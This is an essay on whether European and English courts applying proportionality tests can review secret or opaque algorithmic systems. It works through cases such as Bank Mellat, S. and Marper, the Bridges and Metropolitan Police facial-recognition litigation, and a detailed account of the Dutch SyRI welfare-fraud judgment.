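# Can Courts Applying Proportionality Tests Review Opaque Learned Systems?

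## The proportionality test and the problem of opacity

Proportionality is the standard European courts use to judge interferences with fundamental rights. A court applying it asks whether the authority had an aim important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure helps achieve that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved it, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Judges developed the test in cases about bans, searches, detentions and statutes, where the people responsible could explain their reasons. Since 2018, claimants have also challenged the use of software, including a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and cameras that help British police identify wanted people in a crowd. Some of this software is secret, and some would stay hard to understand even if its owner published everything, which poses a different problem for a judge.

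### Where the test comes from

Proportionality took shape in German administrative law as *Verhältnismäßigkeit*. Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, recounted in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (2026) how the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights adopted it from German law.

Two legal texts matter most. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states, protects private and family life, home and correspondence. Its second paragraph allows a public authority to interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several purposes, such as public safety, the prevention of crime or the economic well-being of the country. Judges derive the proportionality requirement from the word "necessary", as the paragraph does not use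 the word "proportionate". Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights states the requirement explicitly. Any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary for an aim of general interest, all "subject to the principle of proportionality". The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. Where a Charter right matches a Convention right, the Convention sets the minimum level of protection, and EU law may provide more.

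US courts have no general proportionality test. They ask whether the state gave a person due process, meaning fair notice and a fair hearing. They also review laws under tiers of scrutiny, the most lenient of which requires only a rational basis, while the strictest requires a compelling interest and narrow tailoring.

### The four stages, and an Iranian bank

English courts take their wording of the proportionality test from *Bank Mellat (No 2)*, a 2013 sanctions case. It is also a good worked example because it doesn't involve a computer. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered every firm in the British financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank challenged the order in court.

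At the first stage, legitimate aim, the court decides whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a right at all. Hindering a nuclear weapons programme plainly is. Most measures pass this stage, and so do most algorithms, since few people will argue that the state has no legitimate interest in looking for fraud or wanted criminals.

The next step is suitability, which English judges call a "rational connection" between the measure and its objective. According to the official summary of the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the majority accepted the trial judge's finding that the risk arose from banking in general. Bank Mellat posed no greater risk than comparable banks, so the Treasury's decision to single it out was arbitrary and irrational.

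At the less intrusive means stage, the court asks whether a milder measure could have been used "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective", as Reed put it. A milder measure that works badly does not count. The government had thought general financial sanctions and risk warnings sufficient for the other Iranian banks, but it never explained why they would not be sufficient for this bank too. Sales and Rose (2025) pointed out this gap when they revisited the case in a later sanctions appeal, *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs*.

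The last step is fair balance. The court weighs the severity of the measure's effects on the people it hits against the importance of the objective, but only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". The weight on the government's side is therefore only what this one order adds to the effort against proliferation, which is much less than the importance of stopping proliferation altogether. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*, Lord Sumption (2013) set out the effects on the bank. It put its lost revenue at about 25 million US dollars a year, it could not draw on 183 million euros of deposits with its own part-owned subsidiary in London, and it had lost important banking relationships to competitors.

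Bank Mellat won by five votes to four, although all nine judges asked the same questions. Reed, whose formulation of the test is now the leading one, was in the minority, which thought the order was rationally connected to its aim and proportionate, given how much discretion the Treasury deserved in such matters.

Courts differ in how explicitly they follow these steps. The Strasbourg court takes a less structured approach, and Dutch judges use the word "subsidiarity" for the requirement of less intrusive means. Sumption remarked that the four requirements overlap in practice because the same facts tend to be relevant to several of them. A software system's error rate, for example, affects whether the system is suitable, whether a less intrusive method would work as well, and how much benefit the court weighs in the final balance. A court that cannot find out the error rate therefore lacks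 information it needs at three stages of the test.

### Quality of law comes first

Before applying the proportionality test, a court must decide whether the interference rests on law of sufficient quality. The rules must be accessible, guard against arbitrary use, and let people foresee roughly how officials will use them. English courts treat these requirements as part of what "in accordance with the law" means. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) called this "an anterior legal question". If a measure fails at this stage, it violates the right and the court does not consider proportionality.

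*Gillan* (2010), a Strasbourg case on British stop-and-search powers, illustrates how a measure fails. Police could search people under terrorism legislation without reasonable suspicion. Their guidance covered how to carry out a search but gave no criteria for deciding on one, so an officer could act on a hunch. The court found a clear risk of arbitrariness, which was enough to decide the case without working out whether the searches caught any terrorists. It makes practical sense to settle arbitrariness first, because a judge can hardly weigh the effects of a power whose limits depend on each officer's judgment.

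A court can find that a system fails on quality of law but is still proportionate. In *Bridges* (2020), the first English appeal on live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to set up the cameras. But it rejected the claimant's proportionality argument because it thought the effect was negligible for a passer-by whose data the software deleted almost immediately.

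Conversely, as Sumption pointed out in *Gallagher*, a rule that obliges officials to act in the same way every time leaves no room for arbitrary decisions. Such a rule may have the quality of law, in which case any objection to it falls under proportionality. Automated systems often resemble such a rule. A program that flags everyone above a fixed cut-off applies the same test to everyone. The discretion lies with the people who chose the cut-off and the data, and a court that looks only for officials with unfettered discretion may miss it.

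Cases end at this first stage "sometimes, although not often", in the words of the English judge Rabinder Singh. Litigation over facial recognition is unusual in this respect. The claimant in *Bridges* won partly on quality of law, and the claimants in the 2026 case against the Metropolitan Police chose not to raise proportionality.

### The margin of appreciation

The Strasbourg court leaves national authorities some room for judgment, known as the margin of appreciation, on the ground that they know their own society better than an international judge can. The margin is wide for economic policy and national security, and narrow for restrictions on political debate. It also widens when the court can see that a national parliament carefully considered the effect on rights.

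Strictly speaking, this is a doctrine for an international court, but domestic judges do something similar, and in *Shvidler* they used the same name for it. The government had frozen the assets of the businessman Eugene Shvidler after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lord Sales and Lady Rose, writing for the majority that upheld the sanctions, allowed ministers a wide margin at all four stages because ministers know more than judges about what may put pressure on Russia. But they looked directly at the evidence of what an asset freeze does to a family, since ministers have no special expertise on that. By the same reasoning, a police force could ask for deference on what fighting crime requires, but for much less on how a wrong match affects the person matched.

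The margin can also shrink if an authority defends a measure on grounds it never considered when it took the decision. The court then looks more closely, as it would if an agency had put a scoring system into use without first examining its effects on privacy. Supreme Court judges still disagree about how far deference should go. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) described Lord Leggatt's dissent as a sign of "a sharp division of judicial opinion" about what judges are there to do.

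The central authority for new technology is *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, which a Grand Chamber of 17 Strasbourg judges decided in December 2008. One applicant was eleven when police arrested him on a charge of attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. The other was charged with harassing his partner, but the authorities dropped the case. Police kept the fingerprints and DNA of both, which British law let them do indefinitely, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B International E-news, Issue 75*. The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008).

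Two steps in the court's reasoning have remained influential. First, England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be the only places in the Council of Europe that kept such material indefinitely from anyone suspected of any recordable offence, and the judges held that the strong consensus among the other states narrowed the United Kingdom's margin of appreciation. Second, the government had argued that it was ahead of other countries in using DNA against crime, and the court responded that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance", a passage the ECHR Blog (2008) singled out that week. The second point has some force, because a state that moves first would otherwise benefit from the lack of any common practice to compare it with.

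The Strasbourg judges did not define "special responsibility". The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) applied the phrase to the Dutch welfare-fraud detection system, although the Netherlands had claimed no pioneer role and the case did not involve DNA. It also gave the phrase some content by reasoning that the legislature has to provide safeguards because people can hardly gauge how such an instrument affects their private life.

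### Who must prove what

Once a claimant shows that a measure interferes with a right, the authority has to justify it. Sales and Rose confirmed that it must do so on the evidence available at the hearing, whatever it knew at the start. In *Marper*, the British government produced figures on crimes that police had cleared up with the help of retained DNA. The court criticised the figures, as the Law Gazette noted, because they did not show how many of those successes depended on samples from people without a conviction, whose retention was in dispute. Anyone who defends an algorithm with a count of arrests or recovered benefits faces the same objection, because a large total proves little about what the challenged practice contributed.

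Courts do not always place the burden where the theory does. In the SyRI case, the claimants proposed stricter checks when people first apply for benefits, instead of searching for fraud afterwards. The Hague District Court found that they had presented too few facts to show that such checks would remove the need for the system. The claimants therefore had to supply some of the evidence on less intrusive means, even though they had the least information about fraud control.

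Court procedure adds another difficulty. As Reed insisted, proportionality is a question of law, so appeal courts can consider it afresh. Judges must also assess it themselves, rather than only check that the authority considered the right things. But the answer depends on facts, and in England these cases usually arrive by judicial review, which tests whether a public body acted lawfully. According to Brasted, Marlow and colleagues (2025), in *Public and Administrative Law 2025*, judicial review normally relies on agreed facts and written evidence, and witnesses are rarely cross-examined. In its own guide, as reported by Local Government Lawyer, the Administrative Court says that it assesses legality and "is not a finder of fact".

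This arrangement suits disputes about what a statute means better than disputes about software. If a police force files a statement that its cameras seldom make mistakes, and the claimants have no access to the cameras and no tests of their own, the court will usually accept the statement. Judges can order oral evidence but seldom see the need. They are also wary of seeming to run the police. Holgate and Farbey opened their judgment by stressing that the merits and demerits of facial recognition were no concern of the court. The Dutch claimants sued in an ordinary civil court, which reviewed the legislation fully and not just marginally, but it too said it would show restraint.

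### Scores, thresholds and errors

A programmer can write a rule for finding fraud by hand, such as flagging anyone who claims benefits as a single person while sharing an address with a spouse. To build a learned system, developers instead give a program many past examples with known outcomes and let it adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it may be one that nobody would think of writing.

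Such a system usually produces a score, such as how likely a borrower is to repay or how alike two faces are. The score leads to a decision only once somebody picks a threshold, the value above which something happens. The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software turns each passing face into a set of numbers, compares these with the numbers for every face on a watchlist, and raises an alert if the similarity score is high enough. The force used a threshold of 0.6 from January 2020, moved to 0.62 for part of July 2024, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alerts but more missed matches. No threshold eliminates both errors, so choosing one means weighing the interests of people whom police wrongly stop against the interest in finding wanted people. This is a fair balance question, and a judge can ask why the force chose its threshold even if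 people understand little about how the system produces the score.

The false positive rate is the share of people not being sought whom the system wrongly flags. It depends on the size of the watchlist as well as the software, because each added face is another that someone might resemble by chance. In laboratory tests of the Metropolitan Police's system at a threshold of 0.6, about 1 person in 60,000 set off a false match against a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and about 1 in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. A court can therefore learn very little from an error rate without knowing the size of the watchlist.

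The error rate also depends on the denominator. According to the figures in Holgate and Farbey, between 1 January and 10 September 2024 the cameras produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1 per cent of all alerts were false. Both rates are based on the same mistakes, but the first measures the risk to an ordinary pedestrian and the second measures the chance that an officer responding to an alert is about to approach the wrong person. If fewer wanted people walked past, the share of false alerts would rise without any change to the software.

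### Two kinds of opacity

Lawyers often call all such systems "black boxes", which runs together two obstacles that need different remedies.

Opacity by secrecy exists where the operator could disclose how a system works but withholds the information. Governments fear that cheats will adapt, and companies want to protect their products. A court can deal with this kind of opacity by ordinary means, such as ordering disclosure, letting an expert examine the system in confidence, or drawing an adverse inference against a party that refuses to disclose.

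Opacity by nature remains after full disclosure. A neural network, the type of learned system behind modern image recognition, passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic that use millions of learned numbers or more. Every step can be inspected, but no single number corresponds to a reason. A disclosure order would produce an enormous file that the judge, the claimant and quite possibly the developer could not read as an explanation. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, warned in an opinion quoted by The Hague District Court that the user of a self-learning system does not understand why the system finds a link, and that an authority relying on one cannot properly justify its decisions. People can still test such a system from outside by giving it cases with known answers and counting the errors.

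SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, was opaque because it was secret. It assigned points to risk indicators, with more points for less probable ones, and marked anyone whose total exceeded a cut-off as a potential hit. The state called this "a simple decision tree" and denied using deep learning, but it refused to disclose the model, so the court could not check the description. If the description was accurate, SyRI was not a learned system, and an official could have explained it quickly.

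Schufa, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates a statistical score for how likely a person is to pay. It keeps the method a trade secret, so here too the opacity comes from secrecy. Because Schufa is a private company and Article 8(2) concerns public authorities, disputes about its scores fall under EU data protection law, where proportionality applies less directly.

Police facial recognition is opaque because it relies on neural networks, and partly also because private suppliers keep their software secret. It is the only one of the three where full disclosure would not remove the main difficulty. Yet the English judgments on it have mostly concerned the rules that govern officers, such as who may go on a watchlist and where cameras may be placed. The leading cases on opaque algorithms are therefore mostly about secrecy. A ruling that a state may not hide its risk model does not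 settle what a court should do with a model that its owner has fully disclosed but still cannot explain.

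## Four answers to the question

Lawyers who write about automated government have given four main answers to whether judges can review a system that is secret or that nobody can explain. Some hold that an authority that cannot explain its system has failed to justify it and should lose. Others reply that in practice judges read the policy documents and never examine the software. Others think judges can ignore a model's inner workings as long as somebody has tested its outputs. And some would rather leave the job entirely to legislators, regulators and auditors. Several authors hold parts of more than one view. Most are writing about English judicial review in general, where proportionality is only one ground of challenge, so their arguments sometimes need adjusting for a rights case.

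### Whoever uses the system must justify it

One answer is that opacity counts against the authority, because the authority bears the burden of justification in a rights case and needs facts about its system to meet it. If it cannot supply them, for whatever reason, the claimant wins without having to prove that the system is inaccurate or biased.

Lord Sales, who co-wrote the majority judgment in *Shvidler*, would take some of this logic into ordinary judicial review, where the claimant normally has to show the error. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) suggested that courts could move the burden to the authority if there are signs of a systemic problem, because the authority has the information. It would then have to explain how the system operates and what outcomes it produces beyond the claimant's case. He also pointed to public bodies' existing duty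 to make reasonable inquiries before making a decision, which could require them to look into the risk of bias before adopting a system.

Much of this develops a proposal by Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens (2020), in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*. They added a practical argument: an automated system can easily record evidence about its own workings, so a government that has this advantage should be the one to produce the evidence. The proposal also had precedents in English courts, which had already required a health body to release a working version of its model for assessing whether drugs were worth their cost, a council to explain its formula for care budgets, and the legal aid agency to disclose its fee calculator. But all three bodies were withholding something they could have handed over, so the cases don't cover what happens when disclosure doesn't help.

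The best argument in that harder situation comes from Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022). Administrative law has often controlled which procedure an authority chooses as well as how fairly it runs that procedure. A court can therefore ask why an authority picked a model that nobody can explain when a more transparent one was available. Williams thought a "black box" would very probably be unlawful wherever the law entitles people to know the gist of the case against them, such as when their liberty is at stake. Under the proportionality test, a court can consider the choice of system at the less intrusive means stage and weigh its lack of transparency as one of the disadvantages in the fair balance, so an authority could lose even if it disclosed everything it has.

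The SyRI judgment is the best evidence that courts will act this way. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) reports that the Hague court found a violation because the system was not transparent enough and had too few safeguards. It was one of the first times a court had used Article 8 to halt a welfare authority's automated system. The claimants did not have to show that the system flagged the wrong people.

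Still, the argument only works if judges hold an authority's silence against it, and they often don't. Sales said only that courts could shift the burden, and only after the claimant has found signs of systemic trouble. *Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025) describes a request by Public Law Project, a British legal charity, for the criteria a Home Office tool uses to pick out couples for investigation as possible sham marriages. Two tribunals upheld the refusal, and the criteria remain unknown. The claim was under freedom of information law, so the tribunals did not have to decide whether the tool was a justified interference with anyone's rights. But any couple who wanted to challenge the tool on that ground would have to start without the criteria.

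### Judges read the policy, not the model

Sinclair helps explain why judges might never examine the software. She describes judicial review as "primarily a series of process doctrines". Judges ask whether the authority gave notice, heard the person affected and gave reasons. They overturn a decision for its outcome alone only if no reasonable authority could have reached it, and they are especially reluctant to do so when a system runs a mass programme. In a case on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, the Court of Appeal said designing such a system involves assessments "of a kind which the Court is not equipped to judge".

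A court that works like this will mostly see documents. Tomlinson and colleagues expected disputes about automated systems to depend increasingly on design-stage documents, such as impact assessments, data-sharing agreements and training manuals. Claimants can get these more easily than evidence about a system's effects, but they record what officials intended. Tomlinson and colleagues also warned that unlawful schemes are often effectively shams, which promise a lot and deliver it badly or not at all. A judge who finds the documents satisfactory may therefore approve a system that nobody has shown to work as described.

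William Page argued on the law blog Inforrm in May 2026 that something close to this happened in the 2026 case against the Metropolitan Police. Only quality of law was in dispute, so the court discussed proportionality just to check that the force's policy gave officers adequate guidance. It did not examine whether any actual deployment was proportionate. The ruling has nevertheless strengthened the argument for using the cameras more widely, but Page thinks their legality still "rests on an incomplete legal analysis". He attributed this largely to the claimants' narrow arguments, so the case is better evidence of what claimants ask of courts than of what courts can do.

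Data protection law was supposed to reveal more about how these systems reach decisions. After Brexit, the UK kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions and a restriction on decisions made by a machine alone. Sinclair knew of no UK court decision in which anyone had successfully relied on either. The restriction doesn't apply if a human was meaningfully involved. A claimant who has never seen the process can hardly disprove a department's statement that one was, so here too the court is left to review the authority's description of the system instead of the system itself.

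Some evidence favors the other side. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal said it was not its role to decide between two witnesses who disagreed about bias in the software. But Williams observed that it "went on to do something very similar", and she doubted it could have avoided doing so. Telling a police force that it hasn't checked enough for bias is not much use unless the court also indicates what would have been enough. English judges have also dealt with difficult numbers outside computing. When the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees in 2017, statistics on their effects were a key part of its decision.

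### Test what comes out

One answer is that courts should be able to review neural networks because they already review human decision-makers, such as immigration officers, without knowing exactly how they reached their decisions. An official's written reasons may leave out the hunch that came first, and, as Williams noted, even the performance of a favourite football team can affect what people decide. An authority could meet a duty to give reasons by explaining what its model is for, how developers built and tested it, and broadly how it works, without tracing each output through millions of numbers.

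The machine even has an advantage in this comparison, because people can run it on thousands of cases and count the results. Williams argued that we know rather little about how biased people are or which training reduces their bias, whereas we can measure an automated system's bias accurately and check whether a correction worked. She concluded that being able to measure this bias "increases the duty on us" to do so.

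Her worked example shows how little anyone needs to know about the inside. A program has to pick out suns from a set of 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. It flags seven shapes, and four of them are suns. Four different scores follow:

| What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the suns that the program found | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Share of the lightning bolts that it correctly rejected | 6 of 9 (67%) |
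| Share of its flags that were right | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Share of all shapes that it classified correctly | 10 of 23 (43%) |

Anyone can calculate these measures without knowing how the program recognises a sun. But somebody has to decide which measure matters, based on which mistake does more harm. In cancer screening, a missed case may do more harm than a false alarm, so the share of cancers found could matter more than overall accuracy. Williams expected that courts would have to work out which measure suits which kind of decision, and existing law has no rule for this.

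Outsiders also need a way to run the tests. Tomlinson and colleagues described techniques researchers had developed for auditing internet platforms, such as sending a system repeated queries and recording the answers, or creating fake users to see how it treats them. These techniques require control over the inputs. Nobody outside the police could feed test cases into the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, a database that rated suspected gang members by risk, because its data came from police records and partner agencies. The Home Office did not keep the automated checks it ran on EU citizens who applied to stay in Britain after Brexit, so nobody could audit them later. Outsiders can test the outputs of systems like these only with the authority's cooperation or a court order.

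I find two further objections in Williams's own article, and they are harder to get round.

A program can score well by relying on something the law does not let an authority consider. Her example was a survey in which HP Sauce, a British condiment, was the top brand among people who voted for Brexit. A program might guess people's votes well from their sauce purchases. But public authorities may act only on relevant considerations, and we usually expect a relevant consideration to have some causal bearing on the matter. Testing the program's outputs would not reveal the problem, because the outputs would be good.

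Good scores also describe how a model performs across a group, while each interference affects a particular person. Before prescribing the cancer drug vemurafenib, doctors test whether the patient has the mutation it targets. Someone a model flags as a likely fraudster or reoffender may get no such check, and there may be no way to check a prediction about future conduct.

### Give the work to somebody else

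The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, announced a project on automated decisions by public bodies in September 2025. It called judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising such decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. Local Government Lawyer quoted its explanation that public law "developed to ensure the accountability of human officials and not automated systems". Basic questions remain open, such as whether an authority may use an automated system to carry out a given statutory function. The Commission plans to recommend a legal framework.

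Timing is one reason to look beyond the courts. Claimants in England must apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at most. Jennifer Cobbe, whose *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) set out questions for judges to ask about automated decisions, doubted that this was long enough to obtain and assess the data. The information claimants do obtain can also become outdated. Legal Action Group, another British legal charity, reported that this had happened to hard-won information about how officials manually reviewed a tool's results, after an internal change of procedure.

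Courts also work through individual complaints, while one mistake in an algorithm can affect thousands of people in the same way. Sales noted that the English Administrative Court has no formal process for examining claims about the same algorithm together. He also repeated a 2021 Supreme Court warning that courts are poorly equipped to assess statistically whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. That warning is hard to reconcile with his suggestion about the burden of proof, since an authority that had to explain its system's outcomes would presumably answer with statistics. His solution, first proposed in 2019, is an expert algorithm commission to which judges could refer a system's code. Williams similarly proposed that a regulator inspect training data in confidence and certify the system, so that the supplier need not reveal the data to every customer.

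*Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025) reports interviews about this with twenty Australian litigators, campaigners, policy advisers and scholars. The law professor David Lindsay objected that lawsuits look at things "after the fact, after there have been harms". Kate Bower, then at the consumer group CHOICE, called litigation "the last stop" when other advocacy has failed. Yet almost all of the interviewees saw some role for litigation, and Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that wrongly demanded repayment of welfare benefits, helps explain why. Tribunal decisions, press reports, an ombudsman and a Senate committee all failed to stop it. A class action ended in a settlement, which made no binding law but in which the government agreed to repay more than 751 million Australian dollars.

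Handing the work to regulators also assumes they will do it. By Sinclair's count, the UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, issued no enforcement notices, nine reprimands and two GDPR fines in 2024/25. Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines.

### Where the answers conflict

Mia Leslie of Public Law Project reported that people who try to contest automated decisions routinely cannot use the legal safeguards, largely because of a lack of transparency. Sales would count that lack of information against the authority. These claims are compatible if opacity keeps most cases out of court but leads the authority to lose some of the few that are heard. The dispute is then about how much a claimant must know before the authority has to answer.

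**Do courts really apply the middle stages of the test?** Williams described suitability as "relatively weak", because a measure may survive if there is "not nothing" connecting it to its aim. Oddly, English courts have sometimes been stricter in ordinary rationality review, striking down measures whose link to the aim was highly speculative or which did more harm than good. She thought courts could use this stricter approach against a system that recommends prison for people predicted to reoffend, if prison itself makes reoffending more likely. On less intrusive means, she wanted courts to ask whether software that assists an official might have been better than software that replaces one. If judges skip such questions, it makes little difference which side has the burden of answering them.

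**Do explanations help?** Guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute distinguishes six types of explanation, including who is responsible for a decision, what data went into it and how the system performs. Only one type gives the reasons for the decision. French law requires the government to publish source code. Williams expected this to be very helpful for hand-written rules and much less so for learned systems. Sales was wary of explanations that an authority produces after a decision, particularly when the responsible official cannot personally say why the system decided as it did.

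**Are output tests enough?** Part of the disagreement is about scale. Williams pointed out that an automated system may wrong more people than the officials it replaces, even with a lower error rate, because it makes many more decisions. Courts could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test, depending on whether they compare error rates or count the people wronged.

**Do judgments change what authorities do?** After losing the SyRI case, the Dutch government proposed legislation that Appelman and colleagues considered arguably more invasive. Sales thought courts might have to devise orders that give an authority time to repair "an expensive and generally effective AI system" instead of scrapping it. After threats of litigation, British authorities abandoned an algorithm for grading school-leavers' exams and a tool for sorting visa applications before a court had heard either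 case.

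## Does secrecy block review or decide the case? The SyRI judgment

Unlike those British authorities, the Dutch government defended its system to judgment, and it refused to show the judges how the system worked. In *NJCM v the Netherlands*, The Hague District Court had to decide whether SyRI, the welfare-fraud detection system, interfered too much with private life. The court ruled against the state on 5 February 2020 without having seen the risk model or any test results. The state still won on several of the questions that make up the proportionality test, and the court never learned whether SyRI was effective at finding fraud.

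### How SyRI worked

Dutch agencies were linking their files to look for fraud long before the system was called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*). In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators built a separate environment for linking records, which they called the "black box". SyRI received its own statutory basis in January 2014. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, no politician voted against the law, despite serious objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State.

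A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment for an analysis. They had to say which data they would supply and which risk model they wanted to use. The law permitted 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and whether a person had health insurance. The list was exhaustive, but the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that would not qualify.

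One of the state's own examples of a suspicious case was a person who receives social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance meant for married couples. Such a person's data would have gone through these steps:

1. The participating bodies sent their records to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It combined the records and replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes. A separate key file recorded which code belonged to whom.
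2. Software compared the coded records with the risk model. The mismatch between the two benefits would count as a risk indicator and earn points, with more points for rarer indicators. Vervloesem (2020), in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, described this as a search for "unlikely citizen profiles".
3. If the points reached a cut-off, the agency used the key file to restore the person's identity and sent the data to analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate.
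4. The analysts removed false positives and decided who was worth investigating. The data of anyone they dropped had to be destroyed within four weeks.
5. For the rest, the minister issued a risk report to the participating bodies. It could stay in a register for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and no agency could impose a penalty based on one alone. But nobody had to tell the person that the report existed. The law required only a notice in the Government Gazette at the start of a project. People who suspected they had an entry in the register could ask to see it. The court held in paragraph 6.59 that a report significantly affected someone's private life even if no investigation followed.

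Between 2015 and the judgment the government started five projects, including two in Rotterdam and one in Haarlem. At the hearing, the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

### Getting into court

The claimants were a Dutch association of human rights lawyers (NJCM), two civil liberties groups and an association of psychotherapists' practices. The country's largest trade union federation, FNV, joined them. Two well-known authors also sued as individuals, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they had shown no concrete connection between their own lives and any data in SyRI.

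It is hard for people to prove that a system affected them when its operators process their data without telling them. The SyRI case went ahead because Dutch law allows organisations to sue in defence of a general interest. In a country whose courts hear only people who can prove that a measure affected them, the same secrecy might have kept SyRI out of court.

### What the state did not have to prove

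In paragraph 6.72, the court left open whether the SyRI legislation met the quality-of-law requirement, as the Strasbourg judges had done in *S. and Marper*, because it thought the legislation would fail anyway as unnecessary in a democratic society. Courts normally consider quality of law first, and a statute that doesn't say which facts make a person suspicious looks vulnerable on that ground. Appelman and colleagues doubted that skipping this question was justified. They thought it lent some legitimacy to the government's secrecy by treating it as a defect that enough safeguards could repair.

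The parties did not dispute that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim, but they disagreed about whether there was a "pressing social need" for the legislation, the Strasbourg court's phrase for a problem serious enough to justify interfering with a right. The Hague District Court said in paragraph 6.76 that there was. It relied on figures from the state that the claimants had not contested: 153 million euros in social security fraud, between half a billion and one billion euros in welfare fraud, and a further 135 million euros in damage to society.

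These figures show the size of the problem but not how much of it SyRI could solve. The Strasbourg judges raised the same objection to Britain's DNA statistics. At the fair balance stage, too, a court is supposed to weigh only what the measure itself contributes, and the court in The Hague had no estimate of that.

The claimants argued that SyRI was ineffective because its projects had not produced results. In paragraph 6.77 the court answered that Strasbourg case law does not require a state to establish beforehand that an instrument works. It added that SyRI was "not an unsuitable instrument" in light of its purposes. The state therefore passed the suitability stage without showing that the system had identified anyone.

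This is reasonable for a new system, because a legislature can't have results before it starts, but SyRI was not new in 2020. The government had used it or its precursors in 22 anti-fraud projects between 2008 and 2014. The law required participating bodies to report their results within 20 months of a project's start. The minister had announced three of the five later projects in 2015 and 2016, so their results should have been available well before the hearing in October 2019. Appelman and colleagues cite a Dutch newspaper report from that year that SyRI had not led to the discovery of a single case of fraud. The state could have confirmed or refuted this from its own records, but the court did not require it to.

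In the same paragraph the court rejected the claimants' less intrusive alternative, stricter checks on applications, for lack of facts. That proposal was a different fraud policy rather than a milder version of SyRI, but a milder version was available for comparison. The state had cited judgments in which the Central Appeals Tribunal, a Dutch court for benefits disputes, accepted that authorities may link files to select people for inspection. Those cases involved a limited set of data and risk profiles with an objective justification. In paragraph 6.102 the court used them only to explain why SyRI was different. It could have asked why the state needed 17 categories of data when the Tribunal had already accepted file linking with less data. The state, rather than the claimants, would have had the information to answer.

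### Where secrecy decided the case

The legislation failed at the fair balance stage. The Hague District Court wrote in its summary that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

The first gap was the model itself, which the state withheld. The court noted in paragraph 6.49 that the state had also supplied no other objectively verifiable information about what SyRI was. According to paragraph 6.87, the legislation did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk. The parliamentary papers contained a few examples, such as a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. The state gave more examples in court but did not explain what evidence they were based on.

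The state also said that the inspectorate had validated the model and that the indicators had proved reliable in practice. Evidence of this might have been the state's strongest, but it produced none. The court had no information on how the inspectorate had carried out the validation or what the result was. It concluded in paragraph 6.90 that people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, and that people whom the system had cleared could not find out whether the authorities had been entitled to process their data.

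The court also considered the risk of bias (paragraphs 6.91 to 6.94). The claimants argued that if officials search only in poor neighbourhoods, they will find more irregularities there than elsewhere, which then seems to confirm that these are the right places to search. The court did not think choosing such neighbourhoods was always disproportionate. But because SyRI used so much data, along with risk profiles, it might inadvertently link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The court could not tell whether the state had sufficiently neutralised this risk. The human check did not reassure it, because how the analysts made their selection was also secret. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it lacked the evidence to make a finding either way.

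An independent check might have made up for some of this, but according to paragraphs 6.99 to 6.101 there was none before a project began. Each participating body assessed whether its own data were necessary, and nobody independent assessed the effect of linking all the data. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate had a seat in the group, could take part in projects and made the final selection of suspects. The state had carried out a single privacy impact assessment, before the GDPR applied, and could not explain why it hadn't done one for each of the only five projects.

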